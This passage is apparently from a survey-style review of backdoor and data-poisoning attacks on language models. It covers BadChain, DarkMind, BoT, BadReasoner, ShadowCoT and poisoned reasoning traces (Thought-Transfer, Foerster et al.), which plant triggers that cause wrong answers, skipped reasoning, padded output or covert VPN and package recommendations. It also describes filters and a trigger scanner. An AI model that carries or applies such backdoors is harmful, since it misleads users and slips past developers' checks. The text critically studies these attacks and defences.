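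| Letter | 92.6% | 75.6% | 20.9% | 97.0% | 83.3% | 61.8% |

On the three mathematics tasks, Shuffle++ almost eliminated the attack on GPT-4 with the symbol trigger, but it also lowered accuracy by 23 to 38 points, which is too much for routine use.

On the two commonsense tasks, Shuffle++ cut the ASR to 5.3% and 0.7% and lowered accuracy by only 3.8 points, so Xiang and colleagues' conclusion that neither defence is effective overall is too pessimistic for those tasks. Jumbling the demonstrations apparently did little harm to GPT-4's performance there, so it may not have needed worked examples for those questions.

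Some of the drop in accuracy may come from how the team applied Shuffle. Their notation keeps the answer at the end, but in their printed examples the answer is shuffled along with the steps and sometimes comes before the reasoning. GPT-4 may have copied that order and answered before working out the problem. The team also did not compare shuffling with deleting the demonstrations and asking the model to reason step by step. Deleting them would remove the poison completely and may be the better defence for a model that reasons well without examples.

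### Are stronger models more susceptible?

Xiang and colleagues say that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible to BadChain. Their evidence is a comparison of four models from 2023, and the pattern doesn't hold for every pair. GPT-3.5 was almost ten points more accurate than PaLM2 but had a slightly lower attack success rate.

The target-answer rates correlate with accuracy, but they would tend to anyway, because a model has to solve the problem before it can produce the target. Dividing each model's target-answer rate by its accuracy roughly adjusts for this, and gives 94% for GPT-4, 84% for GPT-3.5, 85% for PaLM2 and 66% for Llama 2. GPT-4 still has the highest adjusted rate and Llama 2 the lowest, but four models from three developers are too few to separate the effect of reasoning ability from the effects of other differences between the models.

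Li and colleagues made a better comparison in their benchmark by running BadChain on different sizes of the same model. They used the symbol trigger and full datasets, whereas Xiang and colleagues tested Llama 2 on samples of about 100 to 230 questions. The table gives the attack success rates (ASRs), with the average across the six datasets in the last column.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | ASDiv | CSQA | StrategyQA | Letter | Average |
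|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 82.5% | 39.0% | 0.9% | 21.9% | 95.0% | 14.3% | 42.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 81.1% | 15.9% | 10.3% | 88.7% | 77.3% | 26.2% | 49.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 94.7% | 45.4% | 33.1% | 12.9% | 57.3% | 8.8% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.4% | 27.0% | 5.0% | 68.6% | 83.8% | 52.9% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 99.2% | 38.9% | 22.9% | 98.9% | 96.4% | 22.7% | 63.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models are more vulnerable, with some exceptions. The GSM8K results support this conclusion, but the averages hardly do, since those of the smallest and largest Llama 2 models are within half a point of each other. On StrategyQA, Llama 2's ASR fell steadily as model size increased. Llama 3 70B had an ASR of 99.2% on GSM8K but only 22.9% on ASDiv, although both consist of similar word problems.

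Li and colleagues' results for Llama 2 70B also differ from Xiang and colleagues' original ones. With the same trigger and standard prompting, Li and colleagues' ASRs average 42.0%, compared with 71.8% for Xiang and colleagues. On CSQA, the ASRs were 12.9% and 66.4%, a gap far too large to be explained by a small sample. The two teams' accuracies without an attack were close on every task except MATH, for which Xiang and colleagues had picked easier questions. The models were therefore probably alike, and the difference more likely comes from the poisoned prompts or from how each team scored the answers.

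Li and colleagues also report what they call benign accuracy under attack, which drops from 88.5% to 0.9% for Llama 3 70B on GSM8K. Their StrategyQA results suggest that they measured this accuracy on triggered questions rather than clean ones. StrategyQA questions have two possible answers, and for each of the five models, accuracy and the target-answer rate add up to between 99.6% and 100%, as they would if both figures came from the same triggered questions. If so, the fall to 0.9% is another measure of the attack's success, and the experiment can't show how the models behaved without the trigger. If Llama 3 70B really did answer 99% of clean questions wrongly, BadChain would not be a backdoor in that model, because the behaviour would no longer depend on the trigger.

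The newest model with a reported BadChain result in these studies is GPT-4o, from 2024. In *DarkMind*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave it a single demonstration with a phrase trigger and got a 10% success rate on arithmetic and commonsense questions. They attribute the drop from the original 97% to using one demonstration instead of several. That explanation is reasonable, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o resists the full attack. In another test, on StrategyQA with a common word as the trigger, BadChain succeeded 52% of the time.

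### DarkMind: a trigger in the model's own reasoning

Guo and colleagues consider BadChain a largely theoretical threat because the attacker has to intercept questions to add the trigger. DarkMind avoids this by using a trigger that the model itself writes while reasoning, such as a plus sign, a common word or a particular letter. The attacker develops a customised chatbot, which consists mainly of written instructions for somebody else's model, and adds a rule to those instructions. Users see only the finished application. OpenAI's GPT Store hosts millions of these chatbots.

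With an *instant* trigger, the rule changes the calculation as soon as the trigger appears, for example by replacing addition with subtraction. With a *retrospective* trigger, the model finishes its reasoning, checks for a trigger and alters the answer if it finds one. When Guo and colleagues removed the instruction to check, GPT-4o's F1 score for identifying the trigger fell from 86% to 67%.

The table shows how often the attack succeeded once the trigger had activated it, using standard step-by-step prompting.

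| Model | Operator trigger, GSM8K | Common word, CSQA | Single letter, Letter task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.5% | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3 | 72.0% | 13.4% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.0% | 66.5% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 67.2% | 95.1% |
| o1 | 100% | 68.5% | 99.3% |

This experiment is better evidence than BadChain's for a link between capability and susceptibility. On CSQA, the three stronger models were about 7 to 11 points more accurate than the other two without an attack, but the attack succeeded roughly four to five times as often on them. Carrying out a conditional rule in the middle of a problem is difficult, and weaker models often fail at it. But the experiment measures how well a model follows a developer's explicit instructions, an ability that model developers work hard to improve. A stronger model might not pick up an unstated rule from a few examples as readily.

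The arithmetic figures are less reliable because, with the operator trigger, any wrong answer counts as a successful attack. Llama 3 got 78.2% of MATH questions wrong before the attack, yet the reported success rate was 50.4%. Perhaps the triggered questions were easier than average, but comparing answers to the same questions before and after the attack would have been more informative.

Guo and colleagues also compared DarkMind with BadChain on GPT-4o and reported success rates of 96% for DarkMind and 10% for BadChain. In that test, BadChain's prompt conveyed the rule through one example, while DarkMind's instructions stated it explicitly. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which attack would work better if each used the prompt it was designed for.

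DarkMind also gives the attacker less choice over when the backdoor activates. Addition is so common in word problems that a calculator with this rule would soon look broken. Guo and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and wrote an algorithm to select the sample questions that new users see. It cut the share containing an addition trigger from 23% to 4%, but the attacker has no control over what people ask after that.

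### Is it just prompt injection?

Someone who can rewrite the prompt could directly tell the model to give a wrong answer. Li and colleagues count BadChain as a backdoor, but they list its method as "CoT Prompt Injection" in their summary of attack types.

The objection is hard to answer when an attacker intercepts each prompt. That attacker can read every question before deciding whether to tamper with it, so a trigger adds nothing. They may also be able to change the model's reply, which would be simpler than causing the model to make a mistake.

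A trigger is useful to an attacker who writes the demonstrations once and then loses control of them, such as the author of a shared prompt template. Someone who adopts the template will probably test it, and GPT-4's small loss of clean accuracy suggests that it would pass. The attacker could later submit a question containing the trigger to an application built on the template, or could rely on ordinary users by choosing a trigger phrase that some of them write anyway. The poor result for a common-word trigger on GPT-4o suggests that relying on users would be less effective. Xiang and colleagues didn't test a shared template.

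The arithmetic attack fits the earlier description of poisoned demonstrations fairly well, since it works by example and contains no command for a filter to find. On StrategyQA, however, the added step states in plain English that the answer is reversed because the phrase is in the question, which is very close to an instruction. DarkMind goes further and writes the rule as an instruction from the start.

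Xiang and colleagues also argue that people often won't notice the extra step in the model's output. A user may not know enough to judge the reasoning, an automated system may pass the answer on before anyone reads it, or there may be too many answers to check. Guo and colleagues counter that a step added to the end of otherwise sensible reasoning is easy to notice. Who is right depends mostly on whether anyone reads the reasoning.

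BadChain can still fairly be called a backdoor, but comparing it to prompt injection is more useful for defence, because someone has to inspect or replace the prompt. Most of the literature still uses the term *backdoor*. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) classifies BadChain, ICLAttack, and Wang and colleagues' attack as backdoor attacks without fine-tuning. ICLAttack, which *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced, also places triggers in the demonstrations, partly to avoid the cost of fine-tuning a large model.

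### When the user writes the prompt

A backdoor can also be in the model's weights while the user controls the demonstrations. Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, studied an attacker who publishes a tampered model without knowing how people will prompt it. The backdoor has to work on a chosen task, such as judging sentiment, whatever wording, labels and examples the user picks, and it must not affect other tasks.

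They fine-tuned models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters on a mixture of clean and triggered examples of the chosen task, minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{\theta}) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log f_{\hat{\theta}}(y \mid x)\right] + \lambda\, \lVert \hat{\theta} - \theta \rVert_2.$$

Here $\theta$ are the original weights and $\hat{\theta}$ the altered ones. The second term keeps the two close together, which is meant to preserve the model's other abilities and also helped the backdoor carry over to new prompts. It only partly preserved those abilities. Most of the models kept at least 75% of their performance on other tasks, but some lost enough for a user to notice.

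The largest model's backdoor had an ASR above 90% on all 12 sentiment prompts unseen during the attack. Prompts that gave higher accuracy also tended to give a higher ASR. A user who tries several prompts and keeps the most accurate one will therefore probably choose one that also makes the attack more likely to succeed.

Worked examples could also weaken this backdoor. When Kandpal and colleagues put the trigger into the user's examples but kept the correct labels, the attack success rate fell, and it fell further as more examples contained the trigger. The effect seemed stronger in smaller models. This defence uses the same mechanism as BadChain, but here the worked examples teach the model to ignore the trigger. The user would have to know the trigger to use it.

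Users who had the weights could defend themselves much better. Fine-tuning for 500 steps on ordinary text effectively removed the backdoor, no matter how long the attacker had trained it. Most of the experiments on later training described earlier removed backdoors far less completely. The models were small and the target was a single label, so the result may not carry over to larger models or more complicated behaviour.

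*SABER* (2024) puts a backdoor into the training data for models that write out a chain of thought before producing code. It fits the trigger to each example using the model's attention, the mechanism that weighs each token's relevance to the others. With the word-deleting filter ONION applied, SABER's ASR on one test set was 61.90%, compared with 57.14% for an earlier attack called BadPre and 28.57% for Kurita and colleagues' RIPPLe. These percentages match 13, 12 and 6 successes out of 21. If the test set was that small, SABER succeeded on only one more problem than BadPre. The two were equal on the other test set. Human reviewers detected an average of 3.17% of SABER's poisoned examples, but there were only three reviewers.

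## Backdoors trained into the reasoning of models

BadChain changes a model's reasoning through the prompt, so its effect ends with the prompt. Poisoned training data can build a similar fault into the model. Such poisoning usually targets reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before each answer without being asked to.

### How models learn from shared reasoning traces

Reasoning models have much the same structure as ordinary chat models, as Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, point out. The difference lies in their training. One method is reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check, which the developers of DeepSeek-R1 used. The other is supervised training on *reasoning traces*, recorded chains of thought that usually come from a stronger model. Each example has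 a question $q$, a trace $c$ and a final answer $a$, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(c \mid q) \;-\; \log p_\theta(a \mid q, c).$$

The first term trains the model to write the reasoning trace, and the second trains it to give the answer $a$ after that trace. Special markers in the text separate the reasoning from the answer.

Many developers download the reasoning traces they train on. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) lists popular public collections, including OpenThoughts-114k, with about 76,000 downloads a month, and Nvidia's OpenMathReasoning, with 5.7 million examples. Anyone can publish such a collection. Users can check the questions and final answers fairly easily, but the traces are much harder to check because they are so long. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (Foerster, Shumailov and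 colleagues, 2025) reports that traces are often between 4,096 and 20,000 tokens long, so 1,000 of them can total 20 million tokens.

Reasoning traces that nobody has tampered with also contain false starts and detours. Wang and colleagues' survey describes one project that built traces with mistakes and backtracking to teach the model to recover from errors. A wrong step in a trace is therefore weak evidence of tampering, and a correct final answer does little to rule it out.

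Attacks on this kind of training can change whether the model reasons at all, how long it reasons, or what its steps say.

### Whether the model reasons

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues trained models to skip their reasoning when a trigger appeared (*BoT*, February 2025). They assumed an attacker who fine-tunes an open reasoning model and publishes the result, perhaps as an improved version of a popular one. Each poisoned example paired a question containing the trigger with the original final answer and left out the reasoning trace. The attacker doesn't need to supply wrong answers, because a model that relies on its reasoning will make mistakes without it.

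The attack targeted Marco-o1, QwQ-32B and three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), using 200 poisoned examples and 200 clean ones. The trigger was a short, ordinary question at the end of the prompt. An attack counted as successful if the model wrote nothing between the markers that enclose its reasoning. The success rate was 92.9% to 97.7% with supervised training and 96.9% to 100% with direct preference optimization (DPO). Without the trigger, the models still wrote out their reasoning at least 96.4% of the time. Asking the models to answer without thinking had no effect on four of the five, and worked 56.2% of the time on Marco-o1.

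The table shows how often two of the models gave a correct answer after supervised training on the poisoned data.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1 7B, no trigger | DeepSeek-R1 7B, trigger | QwQ-32B, no trigger | QwQ-32B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (grade-school mathematics) | 94.0% | 15.2% | 94.4% | 39.2% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 93.0% | 25.0% | 87.0% | 35.8% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 53.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 10.0% |
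| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 32.1% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 14.3% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the attack does more damage on harder problems. When they sorted mathematics problems into four levels of difficulty, DeepSeek-R1 7B lost 3.2% of its accuracy on the easiest level and 82.7% on the hardest. Their benchmark results don't fit this pattern, since the same model lost 84% of its accuracy on grade-school problems, 73% on MATH-500 and 69% on AIME. Grade-school word problems may be easy for people but still take several steps, and a model that has to answer at once can't write those steps down.

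The success criterion also ignores any reasoning that the model moves into its answer. After DPO, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 had an ASR of 99.8% but still wrote 641 tokens on average when the trigger was present, whereas the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 18 after supervised training. A model that writes 641 tokens may well be working through the problem in its answer.

Zhu and colleagues poisoned half of the training examples, which is more practical for an attacker who publishes a whole model than for one who contributes to somebody else's dataset. Attacks were weaker when a smaller share was poisoned. Fine-tuning on 50 clean examples didn't remove the backdoor, but developers in the experiments on later training used thousands. The word-deleting filter ONION caught most triggers made of random tokens but only 7% of those phrased as an ordinary question.

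*Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these attacks, groups BoT with older backdoors that link a trigger directly to an output, because BoT does not tamper with the reasoning steps. The survey attributes the attack to an "unthinking vulnerability", meaning that anyone who can influence the markers around the reasoning can make the model skip it. A user could also use this mechanism harmlessly, to save time by switching off the reasoning for easy questions.

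### How long the model reasons

An attacker can also make the model reason for longer than it needs to, wasting the computing time of whoever runs it. In *BadReasoner*, Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor whose effect depends on how many times the trigger word appears. They had another language model add one redundant check to correct reasoning traces for each repetition of the word, leaving the final answer correct. They then trained the same five models that Zhu and colleagues attacked, using 100 examples with the word once, 100 with it twice and 100 clean ones.

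The results for the backdoored DeepSeek-R1 7B, on 100 questions from each benchmark, were:

| Measure | No trigger | Trigger once | Trigger twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output on GSM8K, tokens | 135 | 315 | 458 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 66% | 76% | 80% |
| Output on MATH-500, tokens | 254 | 704 | 859 |
| Accuracy on MATH-500 | 45% | 61% | 64% |

Across all models and tasks, one repetition of the trigger word made the output 2.2 to 4.4 times as long as that of a model fine-tuned on clean traces, and two made it 2.9 to 5.8 times as long. Models trained on one, two and three repetitions wrote even longer outputs when the word appeared four times, so they had learned a rule that extended beyond their training examples. The training data contained 40 poisoned samples, 20 for each strength of the trigger, and 100 clean examples. Yi and colleagues say that 20 poisoned samples are enough, but they are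 counting only those for a single strength.

Accuracy probably rose because the trigger restored some of the ability that the models had lost in fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1 7B solved 92.8% of MATH-500 before any tampering in Zhu and colleagues' tests, while the comparison model in Yi and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuned only on clean data, solved 38%. Yi and colleagues' training traces were mostly under 500 tokens, so the fine-tuning seems to have taught every model, poisoned or not, to reason too briefly.

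This also weakens the claim that the attack causes overthinking. The unaltered model averaged about 1,950 tokens on Zhu and colleagues' questions, more than twice the longest average in the table, though the table is based on different questions. A developer who compared the published model with the original would notice the lost accuracy before anyone used the trigger. The experiment does show that a model can learn to scale its output to the strength of a trigger. A convincing test of how much the attack lengthens reasoning would start from traces of normal length.

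The attacker in this scenario sends the triggered questions to the victim's service. Sending several times as many ordinary questions would cost the victim about as much, so the backdoor would help mainly where the service limits the number of requests but not their length.

Two simple countermeasures failed. Even with a standing instruction to be concise, DeepSeek-R1 7B's output grew from 139 tokens without the trigger word to 386 when the word appeared twice. After fine-tuning on 100 new clean examples, outputs still grew with each repetition of the trigger.

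### What the steps say

The third kind of attack makes the reasoning lead to a wrong answer. In *ShadowCoT* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), each poisoned example had a question with a trigger phrase, a reasoning trace with a small mistake, and the wrong answer that followed from it. A backdoored model's visible reasoning can therefore seem sound even when its answer is wrong.

The full ShadowCoT attack requires more than poisoned data. Zhao and colleagues retrained selected *attention heads*, the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens influence the next one. They also altered the model's internal activations as it generated text, and used a separate text-comparison model to determine when to switch the altered parts on. An attacker would have to control both the model's weights and the software that runs it.

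They tested four small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on arithmetic, algebra, formal logic and common sense. Each model's average ASR was above 85%. According to the abstract, the attack "consistently achieves" 94.4%, but that was the highest single result, for Mistral-7B on algebra. On grade-school arithmetic, the same model's ASR was 77.4%.

Any wrong final answer counted as a successful attack, but models of this size give many wrong answers even without one. The much larger Llama 2 70B averaged only 57.9% accuracy on the BadChain tasks with no attack. Subtracting each model's ordinary error rate, as Shen and colleagues did for style triggers, would give a fairer figure.

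Zhao and colleagues also measured how often the steps differed from the reference solution, which averaged 82.8% for Mistral-7B. This measure has a similar weakness, since a correct solution can use different steps. Some models gave a wrong answer even though all their steps were correct, particularly on the easier arithmetic. In those cases the trigger had apparently changed the answer directly rather than through the written reasoning.

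When *Sleeper Agents* trained models on chains of thought, it also poisoned both the reasoning and the output. A developer might find such poison by checking the final answers in the training data. Two later studies kept every question and final answer correct, so this check would not find the poison.

### Poisoning only the trace

Foerster and colleagues tested whether an attacker could change a model's answers by altering only the reasoning traces. The trigger was the type of question, regardless of its wording. Their main test used four problems, each requiring the last three digits of a large number: a factorial, a product of Fibonacci numbers, a product of Lucas numbers, and a product of Mersenne numbers.

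A poisoned reasoning trace began with one problem, switched to another on the false premise that the two were equivalent, and solved that one instead. The example still ended with the correct answer to the original question. Separate examples linked the first problem to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the fourth. No example contained the whole chain, so a model would have to combine the links itself to get from the first problem to the fourth.

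They added these examples to s1K, a public set of 1,000 high-quality traces, and fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The poisoning rate reached 17.4%. They then asked 400 questions, 100 for each problem, with numbers that hadn't appeared in training. The table gives results for different numbers of poisoned examples per link.

| Poisoned examples per link | Traces that ended on the wrong problem | Final answers about the wrong problem | Correct final answers |
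|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 73.00% |
| 20 | 10.25% | 3.25% | 67.00% |
| 30 | 23.75% | 5.50% | 67.25% |
| 50 | 58.00% | 11.75% | 67.50% |
| 70 | 63.75% | 14.00% | 68.00% |

The poison diverted the reasoning far more often than the answers. With the most poison, nearly two-thirds of traces ended on the wrong problem, but only about one answer in seven did. The fourth problem had no onward link, and leaving out its 100 questions raises the share of diverted traces to 85%. Longer chains were rare. At most 9% of questions on any one problem skipped two links ahead, and at most 3% reached the end of the chain. Results were similar on two sets of programming problems, where 41.25% and 35.75% of traces were diverted, compared with 9.25% and 8.25% of answers.

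The steady share of correct answers in the last column doesn't show how often the model truly recovered. For any number from 15 upwards, the factorial and the Fibonacci product both end in three zeros, so a model that solves the wrong one of the two still gives the right answer. Foerster and colleagues noticed this overlap and thought it might help hide the backdoor. The second-to-last column partly avoids the ambiguity because it records which problem the answer discusses, but an answer of just "0" wouldn't reveal that.

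One of two proposed explanations for the gap between traces and answers is self-correction, in which the model notices that the two problems are different and returns to the original. Only 17 of 680 samples contained open debate of this kind, so it can't explain much of the gap, although some models also returned to the original problem without comment.

The other is a split between the reasoning and the answer. The model often followed the poisoned route until it reached the marker that opens the answer, then solved the original problem as if the trace weren't there. Foerster and colleagues suggest that the model had come to associate the reasoning marker with poisoned logic and the answer marker with correct logic. To test this, they put a meaningless marker where the poisoned reasoning began. Adding it at the start of the answer as well raised the share of poisoned answers from 14% to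 19.25%, the highest for any model whose training answers were all correct.

The training objective directly encourages much of what Foerster and colleagues call an emergent form of robustness. In a poisoned example, the second term of the loss rewards the model for giving the correct answer $a$ after the diverted trace, which trains it to ignore the diversion. They acknowledge this, and one of their own tests supports it. When they gave the last link in the chain a wrong final answer during training, 84% of answers on that link were poisoned at test time, while the average stayed at 14% on the two links that kept their correct answers. Much of the protection therefore came from the attacker's decision to leave the answers clean, and it wouldn't hinder a less cautious attacker who poisoned them too.

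### Poisoning one subject to change another

*Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari et al., January 2026) shares four authors with that study. It also keeps the questions and final answers intact, but uses a target that the training questions never mention. In one experiment, the researchers altered the reasoning traces for organic chemistry problems so that the model would later recommend a particular VPN, a service that encrypts internet traffic, when users asked about online privacy.

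Each poisoned trace combined the original reasoning for the chemistry problem with a trace from a reasoning model that had answered a question on the target subject with the desired slant. The simpler method joined the two end to end. In the other, a language model wove them together and added a remark linking the two subjects. The chemistry problem kept its correct answer, which didn't mention the VPN.

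The main experiments used a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters and poisoned ten of the 1,000 traces in s1K (1%). The programming experiment poisoned 200 of 20,000 traces, also 1%. For the woven traces, the table gives the share of 100 new questions on which the final response showed the intended behaviour.

| Subject of the poisoned examples | Intended behaviour | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Organic chemistry | Recommend an invented chemistry textbook | 79.0% |
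| Organic chemistry | Teach a false rule about which molecules are aromatic | 43.0% |
| Organic chemistry | Recommend a particular VPN | 69.0% |
| Organic chemistry | Overstate how anonymous a VPN makes its users | 22.0% |
| Various programming tasks | Use an unverified package in web-scraping code | 98.0% |

The models never did these things before training. The textbook and the package reach the abstract's figure of "over 70%", the VPN recommendation falls just short of it, and the two false beliefs are far below it. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that false beliefs are harder to plant because they compete with correct information from pretraining. This fits with earlier work by Yan and colleagues, who had difficulty shifting a model's view of much-discussed subjects.

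The target task serves as the trigger, as the subject of the question did in the topic-triggered attacks on instruction data, so neither the user's question nor the training questions contain an added trigger. In the two chemistry experiments, the behaviour never appeared on 100 questions about other subjects, such as physics and mathematics. Requests for a biology textbook or a laboratory supplier would have been a better test of how narrowly the backdoor is confined, because they are closer to a request for a chemistry textbook.

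The content of the poisoned traces also makes the transfer from chemistry to privacy less surprising. The training questions never touch on privacy, but the traces do. When the two traces were simply joined, the second half was a complete piece of reasoning about a privacy question. The model was trained on ten arguments for the VPN attached to chemistry problems, so it didn't have to derive that preference from chemistry.

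#### The gain in benchmark scores

A poisoned dataset is more likely to spread if it improves the models trained on it. In the VPN experiment, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 88.2% on MATH-500, from 39.4% to 51.0% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and from 20.0% to 33.3% on AIME24. AIME24 has 30 problems, so the 13.3-point gain represents four more correct answers. Chaudhari and colleagues describe the gains as 10% to 15%, meaning percentage points. The model with the false belief about VPNs gained only 6.1 points on GPQA.

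These gains are measured against the original model, before any training on traces. They come from the 99% of the dataset that is clean, and scores stayed about the same when the amount of poison varied. A clean copy of s1K would help just as much. The gains help the attacker because a developer who tests the poisoned dataset in the usual way will see an improvement and keep the dataset.

Even that advantage depends on model size. The researchers repeated the attack on models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The two smallest became less accurate after training on the traces, which would give their developers a reason to reject the dataset. The 7-billion-parameter model became more accurate. The ASR also rose with size, which Chaudhari and colleagues take to mean that larger models learn both the useful reasoning and the unwanted behaviour better. All four sizes tested, including the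 original, came from one model family.

#### Longer reasoning and further training

Allowing the 14-billion-parameter model to reason for longer didn't protect it. The textbook recommendation stayed at about 80% regardless of the limit on reasoning length. The false belief about aromatic molecules became about 12% less common as the limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, then came back at 4,096 and above. The model seemed to correct the error at first and then return to it as it kept reasoning.

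Further training on an equally large set of clean traces hardly changed the ASR, which went from 81% to 80%. DPO on 10,000 pairs of mathematical solutions lowered the ASR more but also reduced accuracy. In the 3-billion-parameter model, two passes took the ASR from 60% to 51% and accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.8% to 51.2%. Neither kind of training included questions on the target subject, so neither trained the model to stop making the recommendation. Clean training also left agent backdoors largely intact when it had little to do with the target output.

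### Filtering the traces

Both studies tested whether a developer could find the poisoned traces before training. Chaudhari and colleagues compared 100 poisoned traces with 100 clean ones. A perplexity threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned traces also removed 18% of the clean ones, which is slightly worse than deleting traces at random.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model from Google, then scored each trace from 1 to 10 for consistency, with instructions to ignore sensible detours. When the poison and the target were both about chemistry, a threshold that wrongly removed 2% of clean traces caught only 4% of poisoned ones. A threshold that removed 14% of clean traces caught 41% of the poisoned traces joined end to end and 18% of the woven ones.

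In a dataset of 1,000 traces, ten of them woven, the looser threshold would remove about 139 clean traces and two poisoned ones. The remaining eight would still make up about 0.95% of the data, down from 1%. The filter did better when chemistry traces contained remarks about privacy, since those are easier to recognise as irrelevant. An attacker who wants to influence a subject far from that of the traces is therefore more likely to be caught.

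Foerster and colleagues had a different model, DeepSeek-R1, check their data for logical inconsistencies. It wrongly flagged 43.9% of clean examples, and caught 63.8% of the poisoned ones in one of the programming sets. Discarding every flagged example would therefore remove nearly half of the clean data. Each check took about 45 seconds, so checking the 228,000 examples that Chaudhari and colleagues list for OpenThoughts one at a time would take about 119 days. Running many checks at once would take less time but the same amount of computation.

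### Why the two studies' success rates differ

When every answer in the training data was correct, Foerster and colleagues changed at most 19.25% of final answers, while Chaudhari and colleagues changed 22% to 98%. The amount of poisoned data can't explain the difference, because Chaudhari and colleagues used far less of it. The clean data can't explain it either, because both studies relied mainly on s1K.

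The most likely cause is that only Foerster and colleagues' training data included the questions that set off the backdoor. Each came with a diverted trace and a correct answer, so the model practised recovering from the diversion. Thought-Transfer's data contains no privacy questions. Its model learns to answer chemistry problems without mentioning the VPN, but sees no examples of how to answer a privacy question after its reasoning has recommended one, so its answer follows from its reasoning as it normally would.

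Some of the answers the attackers wanted were also harder to produce than others. A model can add a recommendation to otherwise good advice, and an open question about privacy has many acceptable answers. Foerster and colleagues needed the model to abandon a question with a single right answer and answer a different one. In Thought-Transfer, no target question had a correct answer in training, yet recommendations succeeded far more often than false beliefs. Thought-Transfer's weakest result, 22%, is close to the 19.25% that Foerster and colleagues reached with correct training answers.

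The two studies also used different models and criteria for success, and neither varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed. A direct test would be to add privacy questions with unbiased answers to the Thought-Transfer data, keeping the recommendation in their traces. If the ASR fell to near 14%, the clean answers would be the main protection, but if it stayed near 69%, the difference would come mostly from the kind of answer the attacker wants.

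## Detecting and removing backdoors

The possible defences depend on what the defender can access. A company that fine-tunes its own model can search the training data for poison. Someone who downloads a finished model has only the weights, and a customer who uses a model over the internet has neither the data nor the weights. In all three cases, the defender rarely knows the trigger.

### Before training

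The first precaution is to control where data and weights come from. The hash checks described earlier can show whether a file has changed, but not whether it was harmless originally. When announcing its backdoor scanner, Microsoft recommends securing the whole process of building and deploying a model. It also distinguishes backdoors from malware hidden in a model's files. Ordinary security software can scan for malware, but a backdoor in the weights contains no code for it to find.

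A defender who holds the training data can filter it. Perplexity filters such as ONION flag improbable text, which works moderately well against rare trigger words. Raghuram and colleagues point out that these filters may miss a trigger that is a grammatical, innocuous phrase. In the Thought-Transfer experiments, filtering by a perplexity threshold did slightly worse than deleting traces at random.

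Raghuram and colleagues propose counting words instead. Their defence is for classifiers, and it requires the labelled training data and a model fine-tuned on that data. For each word $w$ and each possible target class $c$, they compute

$$\mathrm{LLR}(w; c) = \log \frac{\hat{P}(w \mid y = c)}{\hat{P}(w \mid y \neq c)},$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the word's share of all the words in examples of that class. A clean-label attacker adds the trigger only to examples of the target class, which raises its score. Ordinary words of praise also score highly for positive reviews, so the score alone can't identify a trigger. The defender therefore takes the highest-scoring words, perhaps 100 of them, inserts each one into training examples from the other class, and counts how many labels the model changes.

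They tested this on the 80-million-parameter FLAN-T5 model, with "seriously" as a trigger in 5% of the positive film reviews. "Seriously" scored highest, at 2.71, and the next word scored 2.34. If the logarithms are natural, "seriously" was about 15 times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, and the next word about 10 times. Inserting "seriously" changed 90.91% of the negative training reviews to positive, far more than the other leading candidates did. When they repeated the search with "negative" as the suspected target, no word looked like a trigger.

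"Seriously" also stood out at poisoning rates of 1% and 3%, by a test at the 5% significance level. That test is weak when applied to a whole vocabulary, because if the scores followed a normal distribution, about 230 words in a vocabulary of 10,000 would lie more than two standard deviations above the mean by chance. The insertion step therefore has to rule out most of the false candidates. At a poisoning rate of 1%, that step would have found little, but the attack hardly worked at that rate.

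The method is weakest against dirty-label poisoning, which needs far fewer examples and so raises the trigger's frequency less. Raghuram and colleagues had to lower the threshold and test more candidates to catch it, and had to do the same when the attacker varied the trigger with synonyms. The method also relies on comparing classes, so it is hard to apply to models that write free text.

Filtering can also remove good data. Raghuram and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Chen and Dai that looks for words with an unusually large effect on a text classifier's internal activations, deletes the examples containing them and retrains the model. The method would delete examples even from a clean dataset, because some words rightly have a large effect on how a review is classified.

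### Recovering a trigger from the weights

Someone who downloads a model usually can't see what it was trained on. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) presents a backdoor scanner that Microsoft built for this situation. The scanner needs the model's weights, but it doesn't need the training data, a clean copy of the model, or knowledge of the trigger.

The scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training data. In a chat model's training text, special markers show where each user message begins. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave a backdoored model only the text up to that point, it often continued with a message and a response from its training data, and many of these were poisoned examples. To get varied outputs, they repeated this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. In 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, the training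 examples that the outputs most often matched closely all contained the trigger. For models with a fixed target output, 54% to 95% of leaked outputs contained the trigger on average, depending on the base model.

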